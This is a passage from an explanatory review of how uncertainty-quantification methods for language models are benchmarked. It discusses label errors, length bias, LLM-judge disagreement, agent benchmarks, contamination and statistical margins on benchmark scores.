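Labelling errors do not have to change the ranking of methods. Suppose a share a of the answers labelled right are really wrong, a share b of those labelled wrong are really right, and the errors have nothing to do with the uncertainty score. Then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

If a and b are both 0.1, a method with a true AUROC of 0.80 will have a measured AUROC of 0.74, and one with a true AUROC of 0.70 will have a measured AUROC of 0.66. Both measured values are too low, but the better method still scores higher.

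Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove that the ranking of uncertainty methods can be wrong when the label errors and the uncertainty score depend on the same factor. Their main example is answer length. ROUGE-L tends to mark long answers wrong, and a product of token probabilities tends to be lower for long answers, so the two agree for a reason unrelated to whether the answers are correct.

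In the six-answer example, one wrong label is enough to reverse the ranking of two methods. Suppose a method ignores the model's confidence and treats shorter answers as more reliable. With the correct labels, its AUROC is 5/9, or 0.56, far below the 0.89 of the real confidence score. The program counts the long but correct answer B as an error. With the program's labels, the length method's AUROC rises to 7/8, or 0.88, while that of the real confidence score falls to 0.75.

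Santilli and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested eight UQ methods with seven ways of labelling answers, across four models and four datasets. Answer length alone was competitive when the labels came from word overlap or similar measures, but ranked last when language-model judges supplied them. The judges' labels also agreed best with human grades, which four people gave to each of 450 answers.

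*The Illusion of Progress* reached a different conclusion about length. Even with GPT-4o mini's labels, the length of a single answer had an average AUROC of 0.69 for Mistral-7B, compared with 0.64 for perplexity and 0.73 for semantic entropy. Wrong answers really were longer in that experiment, so length carried some information. The two studies used different models and questions, which may explain the disagreement. In either case, a new method is of little use if it doesn't perform better than answer length.

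Some of the "length" measures in *The Illusion of Progress* are also less trivial than they sound. The best one for Llama-3.1-8B, with an AUROC of 0.75, was the spread of lengths across ten sampled answers, which crudely measures how much the answers disagree.

### Language-model judges also make mistakes

Replacing word overlap with a judge solves part of the problem, but the results depend heavily on the judge's instructions. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, had one person label 900 answers that three small models gave to 300 questions. A second person labelled 300 of those answers, and the agreement between the two, measured by kappa, was 0.81.

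The researchers then gave language models two versions of the grading task, one asking whether the reference supported the answer and the other whether the answer was factually correct. The two questions call for different grades when a correct answer adds a true detail that a short reference doesn't mention. The table gives the range of agreement with the human labels, measured by kappa, across the three models' answers.

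| Judge | "Does the reference support it?" | "Is it factually correct?" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.02–0.31 | 0.62–0.78 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.69–0.74 | 0.71–0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21–0.38 | 0.43–0.61 |

GPT-5.4 agreed with the person least often on Mistral-7B's answers. It labelled 297 of the 300 as hallucinations, while the person labelled 153. They agreed on 156 answers, or 52%, but a judge that assigned 297 such labels at random would have agreed with the person on about 51%. Claude Opus 4.7 apparently applied the same instruction less literally, so using a stronger judge doesn't remove the need to check the labels.

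When Valjakka and colleagues removed the additional details from answers, the share of correct answers that a judge wrongly rejected fell from 53% to 23%. Answers with additional details are usually longer, so a badly instructed judge could bring back the length bias it was meant to remove. The researchers tested only the labels, so their results don't show how much any method's AUROC would change.

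They also looked at how earlier studies had labelled answers. These studies commonly used ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3 or 0.5, but the thresholds that best matched their own human labels were between 0.03 and 0.07, and even those gave a kappa below 0.5. The original test of semantic entropy used better labelling methods. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 decide whether a sentence-length answer meant the same as the reference, and they labelled the claims in the biographies by hand.

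Santilli and colleagues also warn that if the same model serves as the judge and as part of the UQ method, its mistakes could affect both. Writing style might similarly affect tests of verbalized confidence if a judge favours answers that sound assured.

### From trivia questions to agents

Most of these tests use short factual questions because they are easy to grade. A summary or a long report is much harder to grade, since even people disagree about whether it is correct as a whole. Researchers can divide a long answer into claims and label each one, but they still have to decide whether a true claim that the reference doesn't mention counts as an error.

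Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that the usual division into epistemic (reducible) and aleatoric (irreducible) uncertainty breaks down for agents that can ask users what they meant. Ambiguity that looks irreducible in a single question can be reduced by a follow-up. A test that supplies a fixed question and grades a single answer can't measure whether the model would ask for clarification.

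Researchers also disagree about what an epistemic score should measure. Suppose five of ten versions of a model are certain of heads and the other five are certain of tails. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it means disagreement between the versions, but close to its minimum if it means how many explanations of the data remain plausible, because only two are left. Designers can't use a benchmark to judge whether a score is right until they choose a definition.

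*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests three simple scores on τ²-bench, where an agent handles customer-service requests from a simulated user. The scores are token probability, entropy and stated confidence, each averaged over the conversation. Their AUROCs for predicting success or failure ranged from 0.47 to 0.69 across two models and two kinds of task. One of the better results, 0.66 for Kimi-K2.5 on telecom tasks, means little because the model succeeded 96.5% of the time, so there were only a handful of failures to detect.

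Most agent benchmarks can't show at which step an uncertainty score went wrong. Oh and colleagues surveyed 44 of them and found that only four grade every turn. With the others, a researcher can see that a task failed, but usually not which step caused the failure or whether the uncertainty score rose at that step.

In a larger comparison, *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) tested five models on τ²-bench and on BFCL-v4, a benchmark of calling software functions. P(True), applied to the record of the whole task, had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 on BFCL-v4 but 0.23 to 0.66 on τ²-bench's airline tasks. Comparing repeated runs of the same task often worked best but required three additional runs.

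Token probabilities were especially unstable. A task has many turns, so the researcher has to choose how to combine their scores. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, averaging over turns gave an AUROC of 0.73, while using only the first turn gave 0.23. Of the 240 combinations that Bouchard and Chauhan tried, 91 had an AUROC below 0.5. A researcher who tried several rules for combining scores and reported the best one could make almost any of these scores look useful.

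Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) show in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that calibrated confidence at each step doesn't imply calibrated confidence in the whole task. Suppose a task has two steps, and an agent states a confidence of 0.8 at each and is right 80% of the time, so its confidence at each step is perfectly calibrated. It gets both steps right 64% of the time if the errors are independent, 80% if they always occur together, and 60% if they never do.

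Averaging over a whole run can also hide miscalibration. If an agent always states 0.7 confidence but succeeds 80% of the time at early checkpoints and 60% at an equal number of late ones, its average confidence exactly matches its overall success rate. Lin and colleagues found this kind of late overconfidence in real runs of up to 50 steps. They also found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

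### Contaminated questions

If a model has memorised test questions, this can raise a UQ method's AUROC without making the method any better on new questions. The standard tests are vulnerable to this. Ou and colleagues used TriviaQA, GSM8K and HumanEval, all of them public for years. Baidu's ERNIE could recite most of GSM8K and HumanEval, though the models Ou and colleagues tested may have memorised much less.

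A direct test of contamination's effect would run the same UQ methods on a contaminated model and an otherwise identical clean one, then compare their AUROCs on the same questions. The Hubble models, which Wei and colleagues used to correct benchmark scores, come in such pairs. Contamination could also change how the methods rank, because token probabilities may respond more strongly to familiar wording than the spread of sampled meanings does. Using unpublished questions, like those in ConfidenceBench, avoids the problem but requires writing new ones.

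### Uncertainty about the benchmark score

Uncertainty quantification can also mean putting a margin of error on a test result. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a score of 70% on 200 questions, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/200), or 0.032. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, about 6 points, so it runs from roughly 64% to 76%. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions, and a margin of 1 point would take about 8,000.

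Few researchers report such margins. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. It also cites a study that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 popular benchmarks, meaning the top models' scores are close together. A 2-point gap between leading models is then easily within the margin of error.

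When two models answer the same questions, comparing them question by question is more informative than comparing their separate confidence intervals. For example, if two models score 70% and 75% on 200 questions, the difference is 5 points, but its margin of error depends on how often only one model is right. If only the 75% model is right on 14 questions and only the 70% model is right on 4, the 95% interval for the difference is 5 points plus or minus 4, which excludes zero. If those counts are 40 and 30, the margin is 8 points, so the interval includes zero.

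The formula also assumes that the results are independent. Valjakka and colleagues' 900 answers come from 300 questions, and a question that is hard for one model is often hard for another. If the results for the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the 900 answers provide as much information as 450 independent ones, and the margin is about 40% wider than the formula gives.

Small tests need a different formula from the usual standard error. If a model answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly, its standard error is zero, which would imply that it never fails. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard alternative, gives a range of 84% to 100% for the model's true accuracy.

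AUROC also has sampling error, which depends mostly on how many answers have the rarer outcome. For a score with no skill, tested on m right answers and n wrong ones, the standard error is √((m + n + 1)/(12mn)). With 100 of each, 95% of tests would give an AUROC between 0.42 and 0.58 by chance. With 10 right and 190 wrong, the same total, the range widens to 0.32 to 0.68. One of the models Bouchard and Chauhan tested, gpt-oss-20b, completed only 10 of 200 tasks. In their cases with at least 20 of the rarer outcome, the 95% intervals for AUROC typically extended 0.10 either side of the estimate.

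### What the error bars leave out

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, write a benchmark score as

score = quality + systematic bias + noise/validity

where validity is how well the questions distinguish between current models. A standard error describes the noise. More questions reduce it, but they do nothing about the bias, which includes contamination and tuning a model to the test.

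Wrong answer keys add bias in the same way. A score of 80.9% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified has a sampling margin of about 3.4 points, but OpenAI's audit found serious faults in tasks that make up about 16% of the benchmark. The margin correctly describes sampling error but doesn't account for these faults, so it is badly misleading as a guide to how well the model writes software.

A poor match between a test and its purpose is another source of bias that more questions don't reduce. A million trivia questions would let a researcher measure a UQ method's AUROC to three decimal places, but they wouldn't show whether the method would warn a travel agency that its AI booking agent was about to buy the wrong ticket.

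### Findings that survive

There is good evidence that some scores beat chance on short factual questions with one right answer. *The Illusion of Progress* reports an average AUROC for semantic entropy of 0.76 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.71 for Mistral-7B with the judge's labels, and Farquhar and colleagues' results on hand-labelled biographies also support the finding. Contamination might explain some of these results, but probably not those on the biographies, because the researchers chose people with little coverage online.

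The effect of question type also looks solid. *Why Don't You Know?* compared versions of the same questions, keeping topic and answer length similar, so length bias is a poor explanation for the drop when a question had several right answers.

Precise rankings of methods are unreliable. In that study, verbalized confidence ranked second of 16 methods on questions with one right answer and last on questions with several. On a mixture of all three question types, the best method had a prediction rejection ratio of 0.43, while the plain product of token probabilities, which needs no additional samples, had 0.42. In Ou and colleagues' comparison, results also depended on whether the model wrote out its reasoning. Developers would do better to test a few methods that need little computation on their own questions than to adopt the winner of a published comparison.

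Ou and colleagues also report that larger models have lower uncertainty by every method they could apply. This does little to show whether the scores are good, because low uncertainty is useful only where the model is right, and larger models may repeat their remaining errors more consistently.

The agent samples are too small to establish which method is best, but they give stronger evidence that some methods can fail. Several of Bouchard and Chauhan's intervals lie entirely below 0.5, so in those cases the agent failed more often when the score was high. A developer who used such a score to decide which tasks needed a human check would choose the wrong ones.
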